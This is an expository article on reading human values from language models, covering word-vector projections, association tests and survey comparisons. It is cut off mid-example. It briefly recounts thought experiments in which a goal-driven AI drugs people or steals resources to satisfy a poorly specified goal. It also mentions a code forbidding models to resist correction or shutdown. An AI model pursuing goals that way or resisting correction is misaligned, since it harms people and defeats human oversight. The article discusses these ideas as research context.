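# Reading Human Values from the Internals of Language Models

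## What does it mean to read human values from a model?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by processing a very large amount of human writing. As it runs, it turns words and sentences into long lists of numbers, which carry traces of what the writers approved of, disliked and wanted. Reading human values from a model means using these numbers to measure those attitudes, roughly as a pollster uses answers to a questionnaire. Sociologists took up the idea in the 2010s with simple models that assign numbers to single words. AI safety researchers are also interested because an accurate measurement of what people value might help decide what an AI system should aim at.

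### Why a system would have to learn what people value

Goals are hard to write down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent machine given the task of curing cancer. Nothing in that task forbids stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on, and the machine acts on the goal it has, even if its makers meant something else. Adding prohibitions one at a time does not help much. Soares also describes a system that tries to produce as many signs of positive human emotion as it can. Its best plan is to mass-produce animatronic dolls that imitate happiness. If the designers specify real humans, the best plan becomes drugging them. The system can then respond to a ban on drugs by stimulating the pleasure centres of the brain. Each prohibition rules out one plan, but the goal still omits most of what people care about.

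Programs learn to spot cats in videos from labelled examples, though nobody can write a formal rule for doing it. Soares considers the same approach for goals, which nobody can write down formally either. *Value learning* means having an AI system learn from evidence what people value, instead of giving it a complete written goal. *Value Learning*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, traces the suggestion to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey and describes a learner that considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by its likelihood.

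It is less clear what should count as evidence. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that no satisfactory definition of human values exists, so the learner has no definite thing to learn. Most methods infer values from behaviour, but de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about far more than their actions can show. Someone may care deeply about how a distant country treats its prisoners and never do anything that shows it. A system that observes only behaviour has to infer the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is possible because human values have a rational structure that lets an observer infer some of them from others.

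### How developers set the target now

Any evidence about human values has to be turned into an *alignment target*, a description of the values, wishes or rules that training teaches an AI system to act on. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines the target more technically, as a data structure that engineers can convert into an objective function, a formula that scores the model's behaviour during training.

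Developers mostly build targets from human ratings or from written documents. With ratings, paid workers compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts as a single score, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. With a document, often called a constitution, a model compares answers against a short list of principles, and its verdicts become the training data. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize both methods. The ratings come from a small group of contractors instructed by an even smaller group of employees, and nobody can easily trace how a particular comparison affected the finished model. Written principles tend to be vague, and the document gives no way to rank them when several apply to the same answer.

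A recent example of the written kind is the draft code of conduct that Microsoft released for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code is 37 pages long and will guide development in 2027 and beyond. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any breach of conduct as a failure. Microsoft asked for six weeks of public comment, including on how a model should deal with a person in a sensitive state, and planned to train its models on the code afterwards. The draft asserts that Microsoft's AI is not conscious, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models expresses deep uncertainty about whether Claude could have moral status.

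Ratings also rest on the assumption that people's preferences adequately represent their values, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls preferentist. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 research papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They also describe researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and models that act as judges. A model that grades other models relies on whatever it has learned about human approval, so what it has learned already affects alignment targets, whether or not anyone has measured it.

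Researchers can also ask people better questions. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what matters in a given situation, then asked the participants which of two values was wiser in that situation. About 89 percent felt the process represented them well. But the trial covered only three prompts, including a request for advice about abortion, while a deployed model receives millions.

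### The case for looking inside

Language models may already contain an instrument with wider coverage, as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model that predicts human text well must give "horrified" a higher probability than "delighted" after the words "When the neighbours heard that he had starved his dog, they were". It must do equally well with lies, gifts, broken promises and queue-jumping, in combinations that never occurred word for word in its training text, so storing every case separately would not work. Training therefore favours internal quantities that summarise how people tend to react. If researchers can find those quantities, they can take readings on almost anything people write about, including matters on which people seldom get to act.

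*Mapping the latent spaces of culture* (2021) urges readers to approach neural language models as "models of culture". Soares had sketched a narrower version of this idea in 2015, proposing to identify the part of a machine's world model that represents its operator and extract the operator's preferences from it. Later proposals to point an AI at a concept it has already learned take a similar approach.

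*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay on neuroscience and machine learning, proposes a much bolder hypothesis, that human values are themselves mostly linguistic concepts. The brain would hold these concepts as webs of association in an approximately linear vector space, only loosely tied to innate drives. The internals of a language model would then resemble human values as well as contain a record of them. The essay describes itself as speculative and probably wrong in many details, and the case for measuring values in a model does not depend on it.

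However, the argument from prediction gives reason to expect only that a model encodes how people write about conduct, to the extent that this improves its predictions. What people write may not match what they feel, and the encoding may be too scattered for anyone to find.

### Representations, directions and projection

A model computes a list of numbers for a word, a sentence or a situation. This list is called a *representation*, or vector. Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the same geometry applies.

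The simplest representation is the *word vector*, a single fixed list of numbers for each word. A program learns each word's vector from the words that appear near it in a *corpus*, the text the model trains on. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) explain in *The Geometry of Culture* that words with similar surroundings end up with vectors that are close together, even if the words never appear side by side. For example, the vectors for "doctor" and "lawyer" are close because both words appear near "work" and "job".

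Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich" gives a *direction*, a line through the space along which some property increases, here wealth. The words a researcher picks to mark its two ends are called *seed words*. Because each pair only approximates the intended property, Kozlowski and colleagues average the differences of several pairs (for gender, "man" minus "woman", "he" minus "she" and so on).

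To place another word on the line, the researcher computes its *projection*, the position of its representation along the direction. The calculation is a dot product: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the direction "rich minus poor" is (0.6, 0.8), that "opera" sits at (0.8, 0.6) and "boxing" at (0.6, −0.8). Then:

- opera: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96
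- boxing: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28

All three arrows have length one, so each result is the cosine of an angle and must lie between −1 and 1. Opera points almost the same way as wealth, about 16 degrees off. Boxing leans a little towards the poor end. A word at (0.8, −0.6) would be at right angles to the direction, so it would score exactly zero and have no association with wealth or poverty. Kozlowski and colleagues did the same calculation for gender, using vectors from 100 billion words of news text. Softball and tennis fell on the feminine side, boxing and baseball on the masculine side, and soccer close to zero. Using "good" and "bad", or "right" and "wrong", as the seed words gives something that looks like a score for approval.

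A word vector is the same wherever its word appears, so "boxing" gets one list of numbers whether the text is about a title fight or packing crockery. A modern language model starts with fixed lists like these, then recomputes them through many layers, each of which mixes in information from the words that came before. "Killing" therefore gets a different representation after "the exterminator spent the morning" than after "the hitman spent the morning". By the last word of a sentence, the representation can reflect a whole situation, including who did what and why, which moral judgement usually depends on. Projection works as before, but the researcher must also choose which layer to read, at which word, and after what introductory text.

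### Four things a score could be about

Suppose "eating meat" projects far towards the good end of a direction for approval. The score might reflect *associations in text*. Recipes, restaurant reviews and accounts of family holidays mention meat alongside pleasant words, and a model learns that association regardless of what anyone thinks, on reflection, about eating meat.

It might instead track *attitudes people hold*, in which case high survey ratings of meat would correlate with favorable writing about it. Whether they do has to be tested, because only some people write and writing has its own conventions.

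Human values can also mean the *values people would endorse on reflection*, for example after visiting a slaughterhouse and talking with a livestock farmer. Klingefjord and colleagues use a similar definition, borrowed from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy is a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes. Values that people endorse on reflection may still be wrong.

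Lastly, the score might describe *what the model itself tends to do*, such as whether it puts steak on the menu when someone asks it to plan a dinner. Recent work on model internals often uses this sense. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports a direction inside Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese language model, that tracks whether the model is "on the right track" in its current task and helps determine whether it continues with its approach or tries another. The paper suggests that such a direction could provide evidence about a model's goals without relying on the model's own account of them. That evidence would be useful for auditing, but it would reveal nothing directly about people. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which reads the priorities a model gives to competing values, notes that its value definitions "do not establish a universal ordering of values".

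A result from Kozlowski and colleagues shows why it matters to distinguish these senses. In their word vectors, "doctor" is consistently nearer to "white" than to "black", and "scientist" is nearer to the masculine end than the feminine. They argue that word vectors contain such bias because the vectors accurately reflect a biased culture. The placement therefore succeeds as a measurement of associations, but very few people would want an AI system to treat it as a goal.

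### Yardsticks, reliability and validity

A claim about people's attitudes needs to be checked against people, most obviously through opinion surveys. Kozlowski and colleagues asked 398 American users of an online work platform to rate 59 items, among them foods, sports and occupations, on scales from 0 to 100. For example, respondents placed a steak between "very feminine" and "very masculine". The researchers then judged the projections against the average answers. Other surveys measure approval directly. In the World Values Survey, for instance, people in dozens of countries say how justifiable they find acts such as divorce or accepting a bribe.

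Psychology offers more structured measures. Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, sorts moral concerns under five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The corresponding wrongs are harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion and degradation. In the theory's questionnaire, people rate how much each kind of concern matters when they judge right and wrong. Anyone testing a direction for wrongness can use the list to check coverage, since a direction that responds to cruelty but not to betrayal captures only part of what people condemn.

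Shalom Schwartz's theory covers what people want from life more broadly, in ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Pursuing achievement, for example, tends to get in the way of benevolence. *Nonlinear associations between human values and neuroanatomy* (Zacharopoulus, Hanel and colleagues, 2017) uses a prediction that follows from this layout. If the importance of one value correlates with some outside variable, the correlations for all the values should rise and fall like a sine wave around the circle. A reading from a model that reproduced the whole wave would be harder to attribute to chance than one that matched a single survey item.

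Using the circle this way has a limitation, because two values can be similar in meaning without people caring about them equally. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues ran seven studies in which 1,086 participants in the United Kingdom and Brazil compared the meanings of values by judging their similarity, sorting them into piles or arranging them in space. Vectors learned from text capture similarity of meaning best, so a model might arrange the ten values in a neat circle and contain no usable information on whether Brazilians care more about tradition than about achievement.

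*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when a researcher repeats it with different arbitrary choices. For example, the researcher might replace "rich" and "poor" with "wealthy" and "impoverished", train on a different sample of the same newspapers, or read the neighbouring layer. If opera's score then changes a lot, it reflects those choices more than it reflects opera.

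*Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users say it captures. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Soares retells an old parable about a classifier trained to find tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on photographs held back from training, but badly on new ones. Its makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, so the classifier had learned to detect brightness.

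Psychologists guard against this by checking that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and differs from measures of things it might be confused with (discriminant validity). A direction for wrongness should agree with survey ratings of wrongness. It should also be distinguishable from unpleasantness, the most likely confound, since most wrongs are unpleasant to read about. Earthquakes are unpleasant but not morally wrong, and many people object to flattering lies even though they are pleasant to hear. If "earthquake" scores as badly as "embezzlement", the direction is tracking unpleasantness.

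Validity also depends on how someone uses a score. Opera's score of 0.96 could measure the words that surround opera in print very well and still be poor at predicting who buys tickets.

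## How do word vectors measure a culture?

Programs that produce word vectors learn only from text, so any information a vector contains about nurses or bankers must come from the words that people write near "nurse" and "banker". Kozlowski and colleagues quote the linguist J. R. Firth's summary of the underlying idea, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". If a culture's habits of thought influence which words appear together, a researcher may be able to recover some of those habits from the vectors.

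### From neighbouring words to vectors

Word2vec, the most widely used program of this kind, begins by giving every word in its vocabulary a list of random numbers, usually 300. It then moves a window of about eight words through the corpus. One version, skip-gram, uses the word in the middle of the window to predict the words around it, and the other version does the reverse.

Skip-gram keeps two vectors for each word *w*: v_w for when the word stands in the middle, and u_w for when it is a neighbour. The probability of finding a neighbour *c* near *w* is

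P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

where the sum covers every word *k* in the vocabulary. A larger dot product means a higher probability. After each prediction the program changes the numbers slightly, so that the neighbours that really occurred become more probable and other words less so. (In practice it usually compares the true neighbours with a handful of random words, because summing over the whole vocabulary at every step would take too long.) At the end, researchers normally keep the v vectors and discard the rest.

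Suppose the window contains "the nurse took off her coat". The adjustment moves the vector for "nurse" a little towards the numbers that predict "her". It moves the vectors for "woman" and "mother" the same way wherever those words occur near "her". Kozlowski and colleagues describe these adjustments as nudges that together move "nurse" towards the feminine end of the space and "engineer", which appears more often near "his" and "him", towards the masculine end. GloVe, another common program, reaches a similar result by counting how often words occur close together across the whole corpus, then fitting vectors to the counts.

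Words appear near each other for many reasons. "Nurse" appears near "her" because most nurses are women, because writers assume that an unnamed nurse is a woman, and because other people complain about that assumption. These cases usually look alike within a window of eight words, so the vector records the association without the reasons for it.

### Building a cultural dimension

Early users of word2vec noticed that they could solve analogies by arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". In vectors from Google News, Kozlowski and colleagues found that adding "affluence" minus "poverty" to "hockey" leads to "lacrosse". The difference between two opposites therefore works roughly like a step one can take from any word, and this is the basis for what they call a cultural dimension.

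With *n* pairs of antonyms, where p is the first word of each pair and q the second, the averaged direction is:

d = [(p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)] / n

The researcher then rescales the result to length one. For example, suppose two pairs for wealth give the differences (1.5, 1.0) and (0.3, 1.4). Their average is (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5, and dividing by 1.5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction on which opera scored 0.96 in the earlier example. The researcher also rescales the word vectors, so that a word cannot score highly just because its vector is long.

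The subtraction is essential. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) compared projections with people's ratings of animals, cities and other things. The median correlation with the ratings was 0.47 for directions with two ends, such as "large" minus "small", but only 0.06 for directions with one end. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line. The subtraction probably helps because "large" and "small" occur in much the same sentences, so their vectors share a lot that doesn't distinguish one word from the other, and subtracting removes it.

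The number of pairs matters too. For affluence, Kozlowski and colleagues collected 42 pairs from five thesauri, including "flush"/"skint" and "swanky"/"basic". A direction built from a single pair correlated at about 0.2 with survey ratings of class. The correlation rose as they added pairs, though 40 pairs did little better than ten. Which rich word they paired with which poor word hardly mattered, as one would expect, because the average of the differences between paired words equals the difference between the averages of the two groups.

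The researcher has to choose which dimension to study. Early in their project, Kozlowski and colleagues searched every antonym pair in a digital dictionary for the one that explained the most variation across the vocabulary. They found "steroidal" and "nonsteroidal", and concluded that a researcher needs a theory to decide which oppositions are worth measuring.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

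Psychologists already had a way to measure associations that people may not report. In the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, participants pair words with categories as fast as they can. Most people are faster at labeling flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than at doing the reverse. Psychologists use the difference in speed to measure the strength of the association.

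Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan built an equivalent for vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test, and published it in 2017 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. The cosine between two vectors takes the place of reaction time. The test needs two equally large sets of target words, *X* and *Y* (say, flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B* (pleasant and unpleasant words). Each target word *w* gets a score for how much closer it lies to *A* than to *B*:

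s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size is the gap between the two target sets, measured in standard deviations:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

Suppose "rose" scores 0.10, "tulip" 0.06, "moth" −0.02 and "flea" −0.06. The flowers average 0.08 and the insects −0.04, a gap of 0.12. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.063, gives a *d* of about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the researcher splits the same target words into two equal sets in other ways and counts how often the gap is larger.

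Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the original psychology studies, leaving out some names that were too rare in the corpus. The vectors reproduced every stereotype the team tested. The figures below come from the paper's first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*.

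| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in people | Effect size in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
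| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns agree in direction, but their sizes are not comparable. The human figures describe variation among people and the vector figures describe variation among words, so the 1.81 for careers does not mean that web text is more sexist than the people who took the test. The score is also relative. It shows that one set of names is closer to the pleasant words than the other, but both sets could still be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the word-vector test systematically overestimates bias.

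The attribute list of unpleasant words includes "murder" and "assault" alongside "cancer", "poverty" and "divorce". The test therefore measures pleasantness, and a direction for right and wrong would have to be built differently.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also found that the vectors reflect both facts about the labour market and a prejudice that affects it. They scored 50 occupations by how much closer each lay to female words than to male ones, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in 2015 US labour statistics. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84. In an earlier field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Candidates with European American names were 50 percent more likely to be invited to an interview than those with African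 American names. In the vectors, the European American names from that experiment lay closer to pleasant words than the African American ones did.

### Checking projections against people's ratings

Reaction times capture associations that people may not be aware of or may reject. Kozlowski and colleagues wanted to know whether vectors also match what people consciously report, which was the purpose of their survey. Besides rating the items for gender, respondents placed them between working class and upper class and between white and African American. In the version of the study published in 2019, the researchers weighted the answers by race, education and sex and compared them with three sets of vectors. The first came from Google Ngrams, a collection of short word sequences from digitized books, here from 2000 to 2012. The others came from Google News and from Common Crawl, a broad collection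 of web pages. The correlations were:

| Text behind the vectors | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ngrams (books) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for. That share is 81 percent for gender in web text and about 7 percent for race in books. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the result for race is weak partly because the book collection includes many technical works with little racial content. They had also converted the text to lower case, which left five usable antonym pairs for race instead of seven, and in lower case "black" and "white" mostly refer to colours. They decided not to use the books to study race.

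The vectors matched people's ratings much better for some kinds of items than for others, which the averages don't show. Kozlowski and colleagues took pairs of items that respondents had rated clearly differently and checked whether the Google News vectors put them in the same order. Guessing would get half the pairs right. For gender, the vectors ordered 94 percent of the occupation pairs correctly. For race, they ordered 95 percent of the first-name pairs correctly but only 52 percent of the occupation pairs. They were generally most accurate where people's associations were strong.

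The researchers could not survey people from the past, so they used an existing survey to check whether the method works on old text. In the 1950s, Jenkins, Russell and Suci had asked 30 college students to rate 360 common words on 20 scales. Vectors from books of that decade correlated positively with the students' ratings on all 20 scales, and above 0.60 on six of them, including good–bad and kind–cruel. Thirty students are a narrow sample, but this result bears more directly on human values than the results for class and gender do.

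Grand and colleagues studied how far the approach extends beyond social categories. Closeness between vectors gives only one overall measure of similarity, but people can compare dolphins and alligators by size, where they are fairly alike, or by danger, where they are not. The researchers ran 52 tests, each pairing a category with a property, such as animals with size or cities with cost, and had about 25 people rate the items in each.

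The correlation exceeded 0.5 in 25 of the 52 tests. The best result was 0.94, for first names by gender. The worst were −0.12, for professions by whether the work happens indoors, and −0.15, for cities by cost. Disagreement among the raters does not explain the failures, because ratings from two halves of the same group typically correlated at 0.94. The successes did not depend only on extreme cases such as whales and mice. In the 32 tests with significant results, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, but people's ratings were also less consistent for the items that remained.

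Grand and colleagues suspect that the method works poorly when speakers have no consistent vocabulary for a property or seldom mention it in writing. A method that works for gender may not work for another property, so each new direction needs its own check. Systematic comparisons with attitude surveys came later.

### Class in a century of books

After the 1950s check, Kozlowski and colleagues trained a separate set of vectors on the books of each decade from the 1900s to the 1990s. They built directions for affluence, employment (owner against worker), status, education and cultivation (from pairs such as "refined" and "unrefined"), and added directions for morality and gender. They then measured the angle between each pair of directions. A small angle means that writers associate the two properties. To see how much the angles depended on particular texts, they split the corpus into 20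 parts and repeated the training on each.

Most of the angles barely changed in a hundred years. Cultivation, education and morality stayed close together, and affluence and status lay between that group and employment. Owning a business was only weakly linked to wealth, and bosses scored slightly lower than workers on morality. Affluence tended to be associated with femininity, although men earned and owned more. In the 1900s the highest-scoring nouns for affluence included "perfume", "fragrance", "jewels" and "gems", which fits Thorstein Veblen's observation that rich men displayed their wealth through their wives and daughters.

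Education was the exception, as its link with affluence was weak in 1900 but stronger than any other by the end of the century. In the first half of the century, if two words scored equally on cultivation, the one that scored higher on education tended to score slightly lower on affluence. By the 1990s it tended to score clearly higher, so education had become a sign of affluence in its own right rather than a part of cultivation.

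Individual words moved much more than the directions did. The scores of the 50,000 most common words usually correlated at above 0.9 from one decade to the next, but at only 0.6 to 0.7 between the 1900s and the 1990s. At the employer end, "speculator" and "mogul" replaced "lords", "earl" and "bishop". Some results had no clear explanation, such as "patient" and "expectancy" ending the century among the words most typical of employees. Kozlowski and colleagues warn that one can always invent a story for such a finding.

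Vectors trained on sociology journals gave different results from those trained on books. In the journals, affluence became associated with masculinity in the second half of the century, and owners became associated with distinctly more wealth than workers. The angle between two directions therefore depends on the texts used for training, and Kozlowski and colleagues limit their claims about the books to a fairly elite "literary public".

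### Stereotypes and the census

*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) is a similar study of how writers describe groups of people in American text. It averaged the vectors for words such as "she" and "female" into one point, averaged the vectors for the matching male words into another, and measured which point each occupation or adjective was closer to. Scores based on these distances mostly correlate above 0.95 with scores based on cosine similarity, so the choice of formula matters little.

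Census data provided an outside check on the gender scores. In Google News vectors, an occupation's score accounted for about half the variation in the share of women who worked in it in 2015. For individual decades from 1910 to 1990, the scores accounted for less of the variation, as little as 12 percent in one decade, but a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women throughout. This consistency matters for comparisons over time, because otherwise a change in score might reflect only a change in the vectors. The average score's lean towards men shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s, while women's share of the jobs rose.

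The vectors also reflected stereotypes that the census did not capture. In the historical text, occupations with equal numbers of men and women still lay nearer to the male words. Garg and colleagues measured how far each occupation's score departed from what its workforce would predict, and did the same with stereotype ratings from an online survey. The two sets of departures correlated at 0.81, so jobs that scored as more feminine than their workforce predicted in the vectors usually did so in the survey too.

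The evidence for adjectives is thinner. Their gender scores matched human ratings from 1977 and 1990 only loosely, accounting for as little as a tenth of the variation. Broad changes over time are easier to trust. The largest change between neighbouring decades came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "logical" and "intelligent", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, while words for physical appearance showed no clear trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most typical of women in 1920 and had left the top hundred by 1990. Garg and colleagues advise against relying on the rank of any single word, since "hysterical" still scores as more feminine than "emotional" in the Google News vectors.

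"Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes" uses surnames to represent ethnic groups. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "hateful" in 1910, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. Surveys of Princeton students in 1933 and 1969 provide a partial check on the method. Changes in the students' stereotypes of Chinese people accounted for 47 percent of the variation in how the vectors changed. The method could not measure stereotypes of Black Americans because they share too many surnames with white Americans.

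### A bias to remove or a record to keep

Computer scientists first treated these associations as a defect. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed algorithms to reduce gender stereotypes in word vectors. Garg and colleagues consider reducing them important for sensitive uses such as search rankings. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simple program that judges film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. Since European American names lie closer to pleasant words, a review would score higher for naming a white actor than for naming a Black one. In the University of Bath's *Biased bots*, Narayanan worries that AI systems may perpetuate patterns that society is trying to leave behind.

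Kozlowski and colleagues see the stereotypes as an accurate reflection of the culture, so for them, removing the stereotypes would destroy evidence. They write that it is rarely in the interest of someone studying culture to "de-bias" a model. Garg and colleagues likewise say they aim to use the bias rather than remove it. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a method for finding such associations automatically, and recommends it both to social scientists studying human bias and to engineers deciding whether a set of vectors is safe to use.

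The two camps largely agree about what the vectors contain but want to use them for different purposes. A historian needs the stereotypes of 1910 intact, while a company that sorts job applications should not let them influence who gets an interview. Using such a measurement to decide what an AI system should aim at would require someone both to record the associations faithfully and to choose which of them the system may act on. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that no algorithm can make that choice alone, because prejudice differs from other learned associations only in the harm it does. The same formula gives 1.50 for flowers over insects and 1.41 for European American over African American names, and a reader could not tell from these scores which preference is harmless.

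## How well do these measurements track what people think?

Earlier comparisons between word vectors and human ratings mostly covered a few dimensions, with one team's choice of seed words and formula. When the match was weak, either the property was hard to measure or the team had chosen badly, and nobody could easily tell which. Joseph and Morgan (2020) varied the properties and the choices together in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*

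### Seventeen dimensions, twelve sets of vectors

The study concerns 57 identities, which are words for kinds of people, such as "judge", "toddler", "banker" and "thug". Joseph and Morgan had 247 American online workers rate four identities each on seventeen dimensions, so each identity received about 15 ratings. Respondents placed the identity on five scales, from bad to good, powerless to powerful, inactive to active, young to old, and male to female. They also estimated what percentage of such people belonged to each of five racial or ethnic groups, and how strongly the word made them think of each of seven institutions, including family, politics and medicine. On average, respondents guessed that 47.3 percent of criminals and 42.4 percent of thugs were Black, the two highest such figures for any identity.

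The researchers then tried to recover the average answers from twelve public sets of word vectors, using several lists of seed words and several published formulas for the score. They repeated this with three older datasets of other teams' ratings of occupations, nationalities and other identities.

Across all these combinations, the correlation between the scores and the survey answers averaged 0.32, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation. The average includes many bad combinations, so the differences between combinations are more informative. A poor choice of vectors could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, but no set was best overall, and nine of the twelve gave the highest correlation for at least one dimension. The formula made very little difference. The seed words usually mattered little too, but using the survey's own labels for gender instead of pairs like "he"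 and "she" lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

Joseph and Morgan conclude that how well the vectors match people's answers depends more on which dimension a researcher measures than on how they measure it. The match was best for links to institutions, and it was better for good–bad and powerful–powerless than for active–inactive. It was good for gender but poor for race and age.

Joseph and Morgan also checked single beliefs. For the age of boys, they listed every identity that respondents had clearly rated as younger or older than "boy" and counted how many the vectors put on the correct side. Across all beliefs in their survey, the vectors got an average of 74.9 percent right, where guessing would give 50. In the older datasets, the average ranged from 71.4 to 82.1 percent. But these figures come from the best combination of vectors, seed words and formula for each dimension, which Joseph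 and Morgan chose using the survey answers. A historian studying the 1920s has no such survey, so their results would probably be less accurate.

The choice of test words can also change how strongly a set of vectors correlates with people's beliefs. Bolukbasi and colleagues had processed one set to remove gender stereotypes. Its remaining correlation with people's beliefs about gender was 0.05 for the occupations they had used, but 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's identities.

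### Why strong, shared beliefs come out best

Joseph and Morgan found that how widely the survey averages were spread on each dimension explained most of the difference in how well the vectors did. The two correlated at 0.91 across the dimensions. Social importance alone cannot explain why the vectors capture gender but miss race, because people apply both categories to strangers almost automatically.

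Some invented figures show why. Suppose a vector score equals the survey average plus random error, and the error has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the survey averages for different identities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is

20 / √(20² + 15²) = 20 / 25 = 0.80

If the averages have a standard deviation of only 5 points, it is

5 / √(5² + 15²) = 5 / 15.8 = 0.32

The measurement is equally precise for gender and race, but there is much less variation in race to detect. The identities in the survey ranged from "mother" to "father" on gender, while respondents thought every identity they rated was whiter than an even split between the five racial groups. Joseph and Morgan point out that a list of heavily racialised identities with little gender content might reverse the result. This fits an earlier finding by Kozlowski and colleagues, whose vectors ordered first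 names by race almost perfectly but occupations no better than chance.

Single beliefs follow a similar pattern. The vectors ranked identities at the extremes of a dimension almost perfectly and made most of their mistakes near the middle. An extreme identity is far from nearly all the others, so a moderate error rarely changes its rank. People also tend to agree about extreme identities, which makes what they write about them more consistent. However, the factors Joseph and Morgan studied explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy. The vectors ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly on how strongly people expect them to be Black, but not "liberal", which is similar on the other factors. The researchers could not explain the difference. In one of the older datasets, the pattern also failed to hold for a few identities at the ends of the good–bad scale, the scale closest to moral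 approval.

A second survey is somewhat reassuring. Joseph and Morgan asked 402 other people questions such as which of four labels would most likely also apply to someone who is a mother. The dimensions that most influenced their answers tended to be the ones with the widest spread, so the vectors work best on the distinctions people use most when they sort one another.

The method is less promising for contested values. If half of a population rates abortion at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other half rates it at 90, the average is 50, the same as if everyone had rated it at 50. Contested subjects therefore land in the middle of the scale, where the vectors are least accurate, and even a perfect estimate of the average would match nobody's opinion. A word vector also has a single position for "abortion", regardless of who is writing. Projections can confirm that Americans think badly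 of bullies, but people who want to know what an AI system should aim at mostly need evidence on matters that divide people, where the method is least useful.

### Schwartz's circle without respondents

Newer models can turn a whole sentence into one vector, so researchers can apply them to the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure values. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*. They used a questionnaire that divides Schwartz's values into 19 narrower ones and has three statements for each, 57 in total. One statement, for example, says that it is important to a person to have a good time. Human respondents mark how much the person described resembles them. Pellert and colleagues compared the vectors of the statements instead of collecting answers from people.

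At first almost every statement looked similar to every other, because they share so much wording. Schwartz's circle needs negative correlations between opposite values. The team's solution was to average all 57 vectors and subtract the average from each one. An invented example with three statements shows the effect. Let the first number stand for the shared phrasing and the second for the value:

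- hedonism: (10, 1)
- stimulation: (10, 0.8)
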